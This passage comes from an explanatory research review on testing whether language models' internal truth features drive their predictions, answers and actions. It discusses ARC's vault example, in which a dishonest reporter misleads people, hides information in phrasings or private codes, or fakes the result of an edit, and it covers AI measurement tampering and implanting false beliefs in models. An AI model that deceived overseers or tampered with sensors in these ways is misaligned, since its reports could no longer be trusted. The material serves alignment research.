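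The judgement about switching is harder to fit into a simple contrast between statements and predictions, because the model has to answer "yes" or "no" to an explicit question, as it does when asked whether a claim is true. If the model used the J-space to compare the French sentence with the surrounding language, the swap should have made the two match, but the model still answered "yes". So two statements about one passage can depend on different representations, and an experimenter who swaps a feature and sees one stated answer change can't assume that others will change too.

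In another of the study's experiments, Gurnee and colleagues showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. This made "python" much more prominent in the lens readings. It hardly moved a probe for the programming language whose J-space part had been removed, although real Python code moved that probe a great deal. They found the same pattern for verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters. Real examples shifted the probes by three to six standard deviations, while instructions to imagine a property shifted them by no more than about one.

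This resembles a disagreement item, because one representation corresponds to "Python" and the other to "JavaScript" without anyone intervening on the network. It is also a reason not to treat everything in the J-space as a belief of the model, since the J-space can contain what a user has merely asked the model to suppose. But the experiment measured only the two representations, and did not test which one the model's next prediction would follow.

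### What survives without the J-space

A swap tests one concept at a time. To see what else depends on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues also removed most of its active content. At each token, across a band of layers, they found the ten most active lens vectors and removed the activation's component along each. They spared any word already among the ten most likely outputs, to avoid deleting the answer itself. They ran the ablation at three strengths, which differed in how many layers it covered.

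The intact model almost always correctly answered questions with an unstated intermediate step, and the strongest ablation reduced its accuracy to nearly zero. The same ablation changed the model's predictions much less at most positions in text like that used in pretraining, and the model still wrote fluently.

The researchers then tried fourteen kinds of task. Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on multiple-choice exam questions, judging sentiment and grammar, finding the odd one out, and copying an answer from a passage. But it fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 on others, such as translation, summaries, analogies, simple ciphers and trivia questions without answer options. It's hard to guess which tasks will suffer, since open trivia did even though recalling a fact seems automatic. Giving a verdict of "true" or "false" is more like answering a multiple-choice question than an open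 one, so truth verdicts may not depend on the J-space even though other reports do.

In a further test, the researchers switched off the 1% of attention heads (the components that carry information between tokens) that best relayed J-space content, without altering the lens vectors. In the most affected layers, only 67% of the top 25 words in the lens readings stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% when the researchers switched off other heads at random. But the model's top prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. Switching off the selected heads also reduced how often the model could report a concept that the researchers had inserted into its activations, from 54% to 9%.

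Most ordinary prediction doesn't depend on the J-space, but the exceptions matter for a test of belief. The predictions that changed most depended on something the model had to infer about the whole context, such as the topic of a clinical paper, the historical setting of a speech or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Without the J-space, the model still produced plausible continuations, but they were generic and didn't reflect the inference.

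### When the consumers disagree

Suppose an experimenter has two candidate truth features, one in the J-space and one outside it, and chooses the one that more consumers depend on. The model's stated answer and multi-step reasoning depend on the first feature, and routine continuation depends on the second, so the experimenter would choose the first. But the two results that favor it aren't independent, because reasoning also tends to use representations that are easy to report. An experimenter who tested only continuations would choose the second feature, which might do no more than keep the text in Spanish.

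The result also doesn't show which feature is more accurate. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, their commentary on the Anthropic study, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare it to visual illusions, which can change what people see and report without necessarily changing how they move. In such cases, the person moves accurately despite giving a mistaken report, which they would also reason from. They add that the parallel in language models isn't yet well documented.

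The name "prediction" for one of the three consumers is also ambiguous, because every output of a language model is a prediction of the next token, including the "8" that completes the sentence about the spider's legs. These predictions differ in how the model reaches them. In the harbour log, predicting that the next entry will be in English, or will begin with a date, is routine. Predicting that the ship ran aground in the eastern channel requires the model to combine the route with the soundings, much as the question about legs requires it to identify the spider. Only the second prediction should depend on what the model takes to be true about the channel. If the ablation results are a guide, it may well use the J-space too.

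A negative result on routine text is therefore weak evidence against a candidate, because changing a truth direction may leave the next few words of the log unchanged but still affect the prediction of the grounding. A positive result on the grounding would be much stronger evidence, provided that the change is content-appropriate.

Gurnee and colleagues propose that a model uses the J-space when it must pass an intermediate result to whatever operation the context calls for, and bypasses it when the computation is automatic. They say they can't predict which will happen for an arbitrary task, and suggest that one could define an automatic task as one that doesn't need the J-space. That definition would make it true by definition that automatic tasks bypass the J-space, so an experimenter should decide which predictions count as automatic before seeing the results. Nanda similarly warns in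 *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that it is easy to read too much into post-hoc analysis of such results. *J-Space* also calls the separation between the two kinds of task substantial but not absolute, since stronger ablations, or ablations in later layers, can damage the model's coherence as well.

The effect of an ablation also depends on the layer. In one experiment, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower implied France without naming it. The model had to name either the country described or a different one. Ablating "France" in the earlier layers of the J-space left the model able to name the country described, but made it about five times as likely to name France when asked for a different one. Ablating it in later layers made "France" less likely in both tasks. An experimenter who tried only one set of layers could easily miss a consumer.

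These experiments all changed concepts rather than truth values, as did the swaps in multi-step reasoning, so they don't show whether a model's truth features split in the same way.

### Making the forecast depend on the answers

A designer could build the system so that its reports and predictions have to share a feature, instead of looking for one they happen to share. The Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind the vault example, held a contest for solutions to the problem and received 197 proposals. The most common idea among the prizewinners was to train a reporter whose answers are useful to another AI system, for instance one that predicts future observations.

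In one version, the reporter watches the first half of a video, and a separate predictor forecasts the rest. The predictor can't see the video. It can only ask the reporter questions in ordinary language and use the answers.

Suppose two situations look the same in the first half. In one, the diamond is on its pedestal. In the other, a thief has taken it and put a picture in front of the camera, and the picture will fall down an hour later. A human simulator answers "the diamond is on its pedestal" both times, so its answer doesn't help predict whether a picture will fall. If the situations are equally common, the predictor can do no better than give each a probability of one half, for an average loss of 1 bit. A direct translator gives a different answer in each situation, so the loss can drop to 0. Training should therefore favour the direct translator.

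The incentive to answer honestly is weaker when thefts are rare. If one case in a hundred is a theft, the human simulator's answers raise the predictor's loss by only about 0.08 bits on average. If the picture never falls, they don't raise it at all, because the rest of the video is the same with or without a theft. The method therefore rewards honesty only about events that leave a trace in later footage.

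A more general objection is that the answers can carry information without being true. The reporter could output "the diamond is on its pedestal" in one situation and "on its pedestal is the diamond" in the other. The predictor would learn which situation each phrasing signals and forecast perfectly, while a person reading the answers would still believe that the diamond was safe. Allowing only "yes" and "no" wouldn't prevent this, because the reporter could encode information in its answers to questions that people can't answer themselves. With a private code, the answers to twenty such questions can distinguish 2²⁰ situations, more than a million.

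Some entrants tried to block this by requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. The Alignment Research Center responded with a harder counterexample, in which the reporter describes a complete and consistent world that fits the footage but encodes a message in the details. Some of these details could be irrelevant to the vault, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. A designer could exclude questions about them, but whenever tampering is possible, the footage also leaves many relevant details open, including whether any tampering took place. Encoding much in this way may be too hard for a real reporter, and the organisation awarded prizes to proposals that only this objection defeated. The organisation treats the problem as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker", in which the breaker looks for a case where a training strategy works poorly, so its counterexamples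 describe possible results of training rather than predicted ones.

Rewarding answers that help a person predict the video is worse, because it can favour the human simulator. Suppose a thief takes the diamond but the video never shows it missing. The false answer that the diamond is safe is then more useful than the truth, because it leads the person to expect a diamond in the video, which is what they see. If the reporter says that a thief has it, the person may wrongly expect an empty pedestal.

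Another proposal lets the predictor hand part of its work to an AI system that reasons in human terms. The predictor could get useful help by describing the situation honestly, but it could also invent one. It might describe a vault where a computer in the corner is running exactly the calculation the predictor needs, and where everything depends on the result. The AI system would then do the calculation, but its picture of the vault would have almost nothing to do with the real vault.

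In each of these cases, the forecast depends on the reporter's answers even though the answers are false. Similarly, a trained model's prediction may change whenever a feature changes because the model uses that feature as a code for something else. The change in the prediction therefore also has to be content-appropriate.

### Asking the reporter to edit the predictor

Abram Demski's prizewinning proposal comes closer to the interventions in this field. The experimenter asks what the predictor's state would have been if the answer to a question had been different, for example if the diamond had been stolen. The training procedure finds the smallest change to the state that makes the reporter give the new answer, then recomputes everything that depends on that change. The reporter answers other questions about the altered state, and a person judges whether the answers are consistent with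 each other.

This is attractive because the person who specified the change knows something that isn't in the footage. Suppose they ask for a theft that the camera doesn't show. A reporter that infers its answers from the footage will still answer questions about the thief or the alarm as if the diamond were safe, and the person will know that this is wrong.

The Alignment Research Center raised two objections. First, a predictor may have no small set of activations that corresponds to one fact, which would make the edit hard to define. For instance, if it keeps a list of claims in some internal language, the position of each claim may depend on the order in which the predictor derived them. Second, a dishonest reporter could fake the result. It could behave as a human simulator as long as one particular part of the predictor's state looked normal. If that part looked altered, the reporter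 would treat the alteration as a message, such as "suppose the diamond was stolen", and simulate a person who had been told this. Writing the message would take a smaller change than altering the predictor's representation of the vault, so the search for the smallest change would find the message instead, and the reporter's answers would all be consistent.

Predictions offer a partial check on this trick, because the message affects only the reporter. If the experimenter asks for a theft in plain view and the recomputed footage still shows the diamond, the edit has not changed the part of the state that produces the forecast. But the proposal was designed for perfectly hidden thefts, where the footage should stay the same, so the check can't distinguish a real edit from a fake one.

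### When sensors and reality come apart

Measurement tampering occurs when an AI system makes its sensors show a good outcome without bringing that outcome about. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) argues that much of the follow-up work on detecting it can be done with current systems. It recommends building more benchmarks and training a system that acts, which would let researchers measure success more directly. It also urges developers of unsupervised methods for changing how a model behaves or generalises to try them on cases of tampering.

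In such cases, a feature that tracks what the sensors will show is a third candidate, alongside the usual two. For example, a vault might have records of 1,000 nights. On 940, the diamond is safe and the sensors show this. On 50, a thief takes it and the alarm goes off. On the other 10, a thief takes it and makes every sensor show that it is safe. A guard inspects the pedestal each morning.

| What the model has to predict | Right using "the diamond is there" | Right using "the sensors will show a diamond" |
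|---|---|---|
| The sensor readings at night | 990 | 1,000 |
| The guard's finding in the morning | 1,000 | 990 |

The sensor feature accounts for the model's predictions of the sensor readings better than the truth feature does, even though it is wrong about the diamond on nights when the tampering works. The truth feature better accounts for predictions of what the morning inspection will find. If an experimenter intervenes on such a night by changing "the diamond is there" from false to true, the predicted inspection result should change, but the predicted readings should not, because the sensors show a diamond either way. An experimenter who checked only the readings would see no effect and could wrongly conclude that the model's predictions don't use the truth feature.

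## Choices and task actions as a consumer

When a model acts on a mistake, the consequences can go beyond a bad prediction. For example, if it controls a vault and leaves the door unlocked because it takes the diamond inside to be safe, somebody may steal the diamond. Actions are attractive evidence because they have results that can be scored, such as whether a program passes its tests or a player wins a game. Nobody has to judge whether the claim behind the action was true, so an experimenter can also use claims that people get wrong or have no opinion about.

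### What a task score can reveal

Python's `round` function turns 2.5 into 2 because it rounds halves to the nearest even number, but many people expect 3. Suppose a model has to write a program that rounds prices and always rounds halves up. The claim "`round` turns 2.5 into 3" is a disagreement item because the human-simulation feature may be "true" while the world-model feature is "false". A model that relies on the world-model feature writes its own rounding rule, and the program passes its tests. If the experimenter changes that feature to "true", the model should call `round` instead.

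| Price | Required result | Result from `round` |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

The new program should fail on 2.5 and 4.5 but work on 1.5 and 3.5. General damage to the model is unlikely to cause exactly these failures. The total score is less informative, because a damaged model also writes worse programs. Damage is a less plausible explanation for a higher score, so the experimenter should also look for cases where the model starts with the popular mistake. Correcting the feature should then make a failing program pass.

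Many models can run their own code, see a wrong result and fix it. The final program might then pass even though the intervention affected the first attempt, so the experimenter should score both the first attempt and the final program. The model may also write a comment about what `round` does and then follow it. The action then depends on a written statement, as a conclusion can depend on written reasoning.

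### False facts in the oven and the budget

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave a model false facts and checked whether it acted on them. They used 24 facts, and in most experiments they implanted one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. Nine contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. Five are technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The other ten are false accounts of news events, half set before the model's training data ends and half after.

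The researchers compared three ways of implanting a fact. The first was to state it in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. Claude wrote 20 persuasive versions, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. The second method, AlphaEdit, edits the model's weights to replace a stored association, for example changing the temperature for baking cakes from 350 °F to 450 °F. The third was to train the model on 40,000 invented documents, including news articles and textbooks, that treat the fact as true. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages so that the model wouldn't bring up the fact in unrelated contexts.

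Slocum and colleagues then gave the model problems in which the fact was relevant but was not the subject of the question. For the cake fact, the tasks included writing code for a smart oven and building a web page with a recipe. Questions about causal implications covered topics such as safety rules in commercial bakeries. The last kind of problem was a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from a chain of guesses. The model had to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run.

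The prompted models and the document-trained models usually acted on the false fact in the practical tasks, except when it contradicted basic knowledge. They also used it in the causal questions and the estimates. The models with edited weights mostly did not use it, even when the edit had changed one aspect of the fact.

Claude 4 Sonnet classified each response by whether it fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses. Unlike the rounding program, these tasks had no score for success. For example, nobody baked a cake from a 450 °F recipe to see whether it was ruined. The rates for different kinds of problem are not directly comparable because the classification rules differed between tests. On the causal questions, a response that mentioned neither version usually counted as fitting the truth, while on the estimates it counted as ambiguous.

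One estimate shows why the researchers needed a judge. The false fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices at ratios from the Fibonacci sequence, and the models had to estimate the tuition revenue of certain graduate programmes in psychology and finance. The document-trained model cited the invented research and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also mentioned the research but estimated $23 million, while the model with edited weights ignored it and estimated $23.4 million. Comparing only the final figures would have wrongly grouped the prompted model with the edited model instead of the document-trained one.

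When the researchers kept the number of training documents at 40,000 but made them less varied, down to paraphrases of a single description, the model answered direct questions about the fact much as before. However, it used the fact far less in problems that were only indirectly related to it. Testing only the model's direct answers would have missed this difference.

### The same facts under challenge

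Slocum and colleagues next challenged the implanted facts. In one test, they told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a text that agreed with the implanted fact. In a third, they had Claude argue against the fact over four turns of conversation.

The prompted models often abandoned the false fact. One such fact was that Kansas voters had approved a constitutional amendment on abortion in 2022. When told to answer from what it actually believed, the prompted model correctly replied that voters had rejected the amendment, while the document-trained model still answered that it had passed. Models trained on documents kept most of their implanted facts in all these tests, though they were less reliable on facts that contradict basic knowledge.

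Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, on six of the facts and made it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It changed sides partway through its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases, even when encouraged to look for contradictions. This may mean that the facts had become part of its knowledge, or that its training had not taught it to question its assumptions.

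The truth probes and the challenges gave different results. Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe on 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects, then applied it to statements about the implanted facts. They counted an implant as successful if the probe scored the false version as true and the true version as false. Implants usually met this test in document-trained models, but also in prompted models, which had abandoned the implanted fact when challenged. When the researchers told the models to answer from common sense, the probe's scores moved back towards the truth, and they moved further in the prompted models.

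So this truth direction depends on the instructions in context about what to treat as true. Suppose an experimenter shifted the prompted model's activations along it, from "true" to "false", and the model went back to writing 350 °F in its oven code. The change would be content-appropriate, and the code would be a downstream consumer of the feature. But the model might still rely on something else outside that conversation.

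A stricter probe found some differences that the ordinary one missed. The test used 20 false facts and 20 true ones that the researchers had implanted in a smaller Llama model, plus 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained the probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. The probe classified most implanted falsehoods as false. When the researchers had implanted the falsehoods with documents, the exceptions were all the events from after the end of the training data and three of the five from before it.

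The probe's success doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the other facts. Part of the probe's direction responded to hypothetical scenarios, which would fit a model that treats an implanted fact as a supposition. But another part responded to whether things were normal or surprising, and the invented documents used words for surprise unusually often, so the probe may have detected that wording.

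### Belief and acceptance

L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief, a disposition to feel that something is true, from acceptance, a policy of using it as a premise. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent and build the defence on that premise while believing the client is guilty. In Cohen's account, acceptance is voluntary, unlike belief.

Michael Bratman, in *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (1992), put more weight on how acceptance varies with the situation. Someone planning building work may take for granted that every contractor will charge the highest price in the quoted range, because running out of money halfway would be worse than setting too much aside. The same person would use a different figure if a friend offered a bet on the actual cost. Bratman held that a reasonable person's beliefs depend on the evidence and, at any one time, stay the same across contexts.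 What the person accepts can also depend on practical reasons, and so can vary between contexts.

Bratman's version is easier to apply to a language model because it doesn't require knowing whether the model feels anything. The prompted model is like the lawyer. It writes 450 °F because the system prompt gives it a reason to, and it returns to 350 °F when another instruction removes that reason. The document-trained model behaves more like someone who believes the figure, since it keeps using 450 °F when the instructions change.

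A feature that tracks what the current conversation takes as given is therefore another candidate in any test that relies on actions. The model's code, plans and choices would depend on it, so it would pass a test that checks only whether the model uses it in tasks. The cake item distinguishes it from a human-simulation feature, since people in general believe the 350 °F figure. But the usual disagreement items, in which popular opinion differs from the facts, would not reveal it unless the context also asserted something false.

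### Separating them by scrutiny and stakes

Telling a model to pretend is a useful comparison because it produces acceptance by design. Slocum and colleagues told the original model that a fact was false but that it should answer all questions as if it were true. The model scored well on open and multiple-choice questions about the fact, so these tests can't detect pretence. It scored badly when it also had to examine its own reasoning.

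They also trained a model on conversations in which a system prompt told it to pretend. When they removed the system prompt, the model stopped acting as if the fact were true. Training on documents that clearly warned that their contents were false still implanted all but the most implausible facts. So a model can learn to go along with a claim in one setting without using it elsewhere, but a warning in the training text doesn't necessarily limit what it learns in this way.

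Raising the stakes is another way to separate acceptance from belief. Bratman compares a chair and a ladder that someone thinks equally likely to be in good condition. The person sits on the chair without a thought but checks the ladder before climbing it, because a fall would be much worse. For a model, let p be the probability it gives to a claim. Let acting on the claim be worth 1 because it satisfies the user, and let it cause a loss L if the claim is false. The expected gain is

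1 − (1 − p)L

which is positive only if L is less than 1/(1 − p). A model that gives the claim a probability of 0.95 should act on it until the loss reaches 20. A model that is pretending, and gives it a probability of 0.02, should stop when the loss reaches about 1.02. Between these values, one acts on the claim and the other doesn't. Above 20, both refuse, so an experimenter who makes the danger too great would lose the contrast.

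Slocum and colleagues tried a version of this test using scenarios where a wrong response would cause real harm. The pretending model used the false fact much less than the document-trained model, both for the technical falsehoods and for the events from before the training cutoff. This is good evidence that the two models differed in more than how firmly they had learned to repeat a sentence. But the test works only if the model gives weight to avoiding harm while playing a role. A model might also refuse because a request sounds dangerous, regardless of what it believes.

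Scrutiny also has a weakness, because a model may defer to whoever challenges it. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true facts, the document-trained models often abandoned the implanted ones. But search results that supported the false facts also strongly affected the original model, which had learned the truth in ordinary training. Giving way to such evidence therefore does not show that a model had only accepted the claim. A better challenge asks the model to reconsider without giving it new evidence, and the experimenter should test facts from its ordinary training the same way for comparison.

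Even then, the result may not be clear. One document-trained model used the inverse-cube law of gravity to solve physics problems but could pick it out as false when asked to criticise a text. Whether it believed the law seems to depend on which of its tasks one looks at. (A model can also act on a claim that it has just rejected itself, which is a separate problem.)

These experiments changed the whole model or its instructions. They can't identify which internal feature the actions depended on, because that requires intervening on the activations.

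### Editing confidence

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied the choice between answering a question and declining to. They first gave models factual questions with four possible answers, then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in the first round. In the second round, where it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly. When its first-round confidence was ten percentage points higher, it was about 12 points less likely to abstain. The difficulty of the question and how easily a search could find relevant material were much weaker predictors. This part of the study is correlational.

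For the causal part, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They chose 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. On 25, its best answer was much more probable than abstaining, and on the other 25 the gap was small or absent. They then steered the model on 500 other questions along the difference between the two groups' average activations. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of these questions. The strongest steering towards high confidence reduced this to 7.0%, and the strongest steering in the opposite direction raised it to 66.5%.

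The intervention clearly changed the choice, but it's less clear whether it did so by changing confidence. The researchers had selected the questions by comparing the best answer with the option to abstain, so the direction may partly represent a preference for answering. Using a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the routes it might have taken, they attributed 67% of the effect to probability moving from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. But the model picks whichever option is most probable, so measuring the first route is almost the same as measuring the choice. Intervening with a direction from the first round, when the model couldn't abstain, would be a better test.

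Even if the direction represents confidence, it isn't a truth feature, because it reflects how sure the model is of its own answer and doesn't mark a particular statement as true or false. The activations where the researchers steered also held only a little information about whether an answer was right. A probe on them ranked correct answers above incorrect ones 59% of the time, where chance is 50%. After accounting for the model's confidence, the researchers found no further information about correctness that helped predict when the model would abstain.

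When the researchers separately asked four models how likely their answers were to be right, each model's stated confidence predicted correctness less well than its answer probabilities did. Stated confidence still helped predict when the model would abstain, even after the researchers accounted for those probabilities. An action can evidently be related to a less accurate signal as well as a more accurate one, so choosing candidates by accuracy could miss signals that are related to the model's actions.

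A further experiment shows how a real effect could go unnoticed. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence was below a threshold T, and varied T. Leaving out a small correction for difficulty, the threshold at which the model abstained half the time was

T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both quantities in per cent. At 80% confidence, this gives 46.4%. The model was therefore much more cautious than its instructions, which would have had it answer at any threshold below 80%. If its confidence is far from the point where it is undecided, a moderate change may not alter what it does.

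Sadeghi and Becker found a similar difference when they steered three models towards "unknown". Steering raised the abstention rate by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where a model's wrong answer varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points where it kept giving the same wrong answer. The state they edited was also not a truth feature, but tests of truth features need the same precaution. An experimenter should include choices on which the model is close to undecided, because otherwise a feature that affects actions may appear not to.

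### Editing the favoured answer

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model chooses between two competing answers. A typical prompt cites the BBC as saying that the capital of France is New York, then asks for the capital. The model writes out its reasoning and gives a final answer. The researchers refer to the answer as an action and to the internal representations of "Paris" and "New York" as beliefs.

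To measure how strongly the model represents each answer, they take an activation from its reasoning and insert it in place of the x in a separate run with the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the text that follows mentions Paris, they count the activation as containing "Paris". They repeat this across positions and layers. An answer's belief dominance is the share of activations that contain it. If Paris appears in 60% of activations and New York in 15%, the difference is 0.45 in favour of Paris.

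The study has a correlational part and a causal part. In the correlational part, the dominant answer in the activations tended to be the model's final answer. In the causal part, the researchers took an activation that contained the answer the model had not chosen and added it repeatedly while the model reasoned, stopping before the final answer. The gap between the two answers' scores moved in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer they strengthened, compared with 50% expected by chance.

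These figures count any shift in the right direction, however small, so they are not the share of answers that changed. The intervention also took place while the model was writing its reasoning, so its effect on the final choice may have come through that text.

The edited state represents one particular answer, such as New York, much as the "spider" feature represents an animal. It doesn't mark "New York is the capital of France" as true, so it isn't a truth feature either. The study is good evidence that this state influences what the model says, but it provides no separate downstream consumer, because the action is also a stated answer.

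Belief dominance also behaves more like acceptance than belief. When Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave Gemma a false claim and told it to trust its own knowledge in a conflict, the median difference was −0.01, so neither answer dominated. When they told it to treat the user's word as authoritative, the median fell to −0.49, strongly in favour of the false answer. Neither instruction gives evidence about the fact. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define beliefs by their role in guiding behaviour, which doesn't separate what a model believes from what it has agreed to assume.

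### Editing a plan

Many game-playing agents produce no language, so they provide a cleaner example of an action that doesn't depend on a statement. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The network learned from rewards alone and had no built-in planner.

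The researchers trained linear probes to read, for each square of the warehouse, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, these readings mapped the agent's intended moves. In levels with a short route and a longer one, the researchers then added the probes' vectors to the activations at chosen squares. This could make the agent take the longer route, and the agent filled in parts of the new plan that the researchers had not written. Editing the plan therefore changed the agent's actions, whereas editing the board in Othello-GPT changed which moves the network predicted as legal.

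The edited state represents what the agent will do, not how the warehouse is, so it is again not a truth feature. If an experimenter writes a detour into the plan and the agent takes it, the agent's moves depend on its plan, but its representation of the warehouse may not have contributed to the change. A closer test of belief would make the agent represent an open corridor as blocked and leave the plan alone. The agent should then find the detour by itself, and it should fail in a level where the corridor is the only way through.

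## When a model's stated judgement and the state it acts on differ

An experimenter can ask a model whether a claim is true and separately give it a task in which it could rely on the claim. The model may call the claim false but still rely on it in the task. If so, one feature might control the model's stated judgement while another controls whether it uses the claim.

A model's verdict on a claim and its use of that claim dissociate when an intervention changes one but not the other. Changing a feature might switch the verdict from "false" to "true" while the model uses the claim exactly as before, or it might make the model stop using the claim while the verdict stays the same. Either result alone is weak evidence that the two are separate, because the measure that didn't change may be harder to change. The evidence is much stronger if, on the same items, one feature changes only the verdict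 and another changes only the use.

Disagreement alone between a probe and a stated answer is even weaker evidence. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with the readings of linear probes. On two of the three sets of questions, the model and the probe rarely gave opposite answers with high confidence. More often, one of them had low confidence, or each was more accurate on different questions. For GPT-J, a weighted average of the model's answers and the probe's readings got 90.5% of science questions right, compared with 84.1% for the answers alone and 88.6% for the probe alone. Most disagreements therefore gave no reason to think that the model "knew" the answer and said something else.

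### One problem, three tasks

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, looked for a gap between checking a claim and using it. They ran more than ten million trials on twelve open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families. In their opening example, a model has to calculate 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, but a calculator reports 137. The researchers turned each such problem into three separate tasks:

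- generating, in which the model sees only the problem and solves it;
- checking, in which it sees the problem and the value 137, and judges whether 137 is correct;
- using, in which it sees the calculator's report and has to solve the original problem.

A model that answers 137 in the last task has adopted the candidate. Each task has its own prompt, so a verdict in the checking task can't affect the answer in the using task through the transcript.

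An error of exactly 10 matters because it leaves the last digit unchanged. The last digit of a sum or product depends only on the last digits of the numbers in it, which gives a quick way to check an answer. Here, 4 × 8 ends in 2 and 2 + 5 is 7, so the answer must end in 7. This rules out 138 but not 137. Llama-3.1-8B accepted values that were 10 too high on 63% of trials and values that were 11 too high on only 36%, which suggests that it was checking the last digit.

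But models already assigned higher probability to values with the right last digit before they were shown a candidate, which offers another explanation. When Kawada and Kellis compared candidates that a model had rated about equally probable beforehand, the advantage of the right last digit vanished in Llama-3.1-8B but remained in both Gemma models. So the same behaviour can arise whether or not the model uses a check.

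### Recruitment

To separate these influences, the researchers describe how a message changes the odds between the candidate and the true answer. In simplified form,

log-odds after = k × log-odds before + s + ρV

Here k is the weight on the model's earlier preference, and k was between 0.20 and 0.65 in the nine models tested on arithmetic. s covers other influences, such as whether the value seems to come from a tool. V is the log-odds the model gives to the candidate being valid when its only task is to check the candidate, and ρ is how much the model recruits that check.

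Suppose a model's log-odds for 137 against 127 start at −2, k is 0.5, s is 4, and V is −5, a confident rejection. (These numbers are invented.) If ρ is 0, the log-odds become −1 + 4 = 3, so the model chooses 137 over 127 with a probability of 95%. If ρ is 0.5, the probability is 62%, and if ρ is 1, it is 12%. When someone asks the model to check 137, it rejects it equally firmly in all three cases.

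The formal definition is causal:

ρ = ∂/∂ν E[Δ | set V = ν]

where Δ is the change in log-odds that the message produces, and the problem, the message and the candidate all stay fixed. Recruitment is therefore the controlled direct effect of the check on use. A correlation isn't enough, because the check and the final answer depend on the same problem and could vary together even if neither affected the other.

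### Rejected in one task, adopted in another

The most striking results come from logic puzzles in which the model has to make each of 8 to 14 variables true or false so that every clause in a list holds. One such clause is "x1 or not x4 or x7". Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires going through the list once. In one puzzle, the prompt shows a solver's assignment, which breaks 2 of the 16 clauses.

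Each model received invalid assignments to use in 236,820 trials, and every model adopted between 93% and 100% of them. In a separate task, the models checked 2,287 invalid assignments and had room to write out their working. Eleven models rejected at least 90% of these, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. The models then adopted 93% to 100% of the assignments they had rejected. Qwen3-32B adopted all of them, although it had rejected every invalid assignment in the checking task.

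This is good evidence that a model able to check an assignment won't necessarily use that ability, but weaker evidence that the model ignored a verdict it had already reached, because the prompts differed. The checking prompt let the model work through the clauses, while the using prompt required an answer with "no explanations, no working", and the versions with a tool instructed the model to use it. When the models also had to answer the checking prompt at once, ten of the twelve did no better than chance on a score that weighted valid and invalid assignments equally.

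So most of the models probably hadn't worked out that the assignment was invalid when they adopted it. In the formula, V would then be close to 0, and so would ρV, whatever ρ is. Kawada and Kellis reply that eleven models could judge individual clauses with a balanced accuracy of 67% to 100%. But a model that can judge one clause hasn't necessarily judged up to 84 of them silently.

The models also had little reason to depart from the solver's assignment. The prompt required a complete assignment, and Ministral-3B, for example, solved only 2.6% of the puzzles unaided. If it had rejected the solver's assignment, it would probably have replaced it with another invalid one.

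The researchers also gave the models physics and molecular biology problems and let them write out their working before the final answer. Ten of the twelve models wrote almost none, with a median of at most 33 tokens out of the 4,096 available. Gemma-4-31B wrote more. On electrical circuits and DNA sequences, it adopted 93% of wrong candidates when it had to answer at once. With working allowed, it adopted 45% when its working was in the shortest third and 21% when it was in the longest third. Longer working may partly reflect which problems the model found difficult, but the result suggests that checking a candidate during the task can affect whether the model uses it.

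### Steering the check

Intervening on the activations tests recruitment more directly. Kawada and Kellis looked for a direction that separates candidates with the correct last digit from those without it. Linear probes could read this distinction in both Llama-3.1-8B and the small Gemma-4-E4B, scoring 0.84 and 0.75, against about 0.47 for probes trained on shuffled labels. If readability were enough for recruitment, the direction should have mattered at least as much in Llama as in Gemma.

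Steering along the direction had a larger effect than steering along a random direction of the same size in Gemma, but not in Llama. In Gemma, it moved the odds between the candidate and the truth 4.3 times as much as the random direction did, and 7.5 times as much on 250 new items with a newly fitted direction. Both figures for Llama were about 0.8. The researchers then steered while the models wrote their answers to 200 items. Gemma's acceptance of the wrong value rose from 37% to 53% between the two extremes of steering, compared with a rise of 1.5 percentage points for a random direction. Llama's fell by 1 percentage point, with an interval that included zero. A search through the layers found 18 in Gemma where steering had a large effect, and none in Llama.

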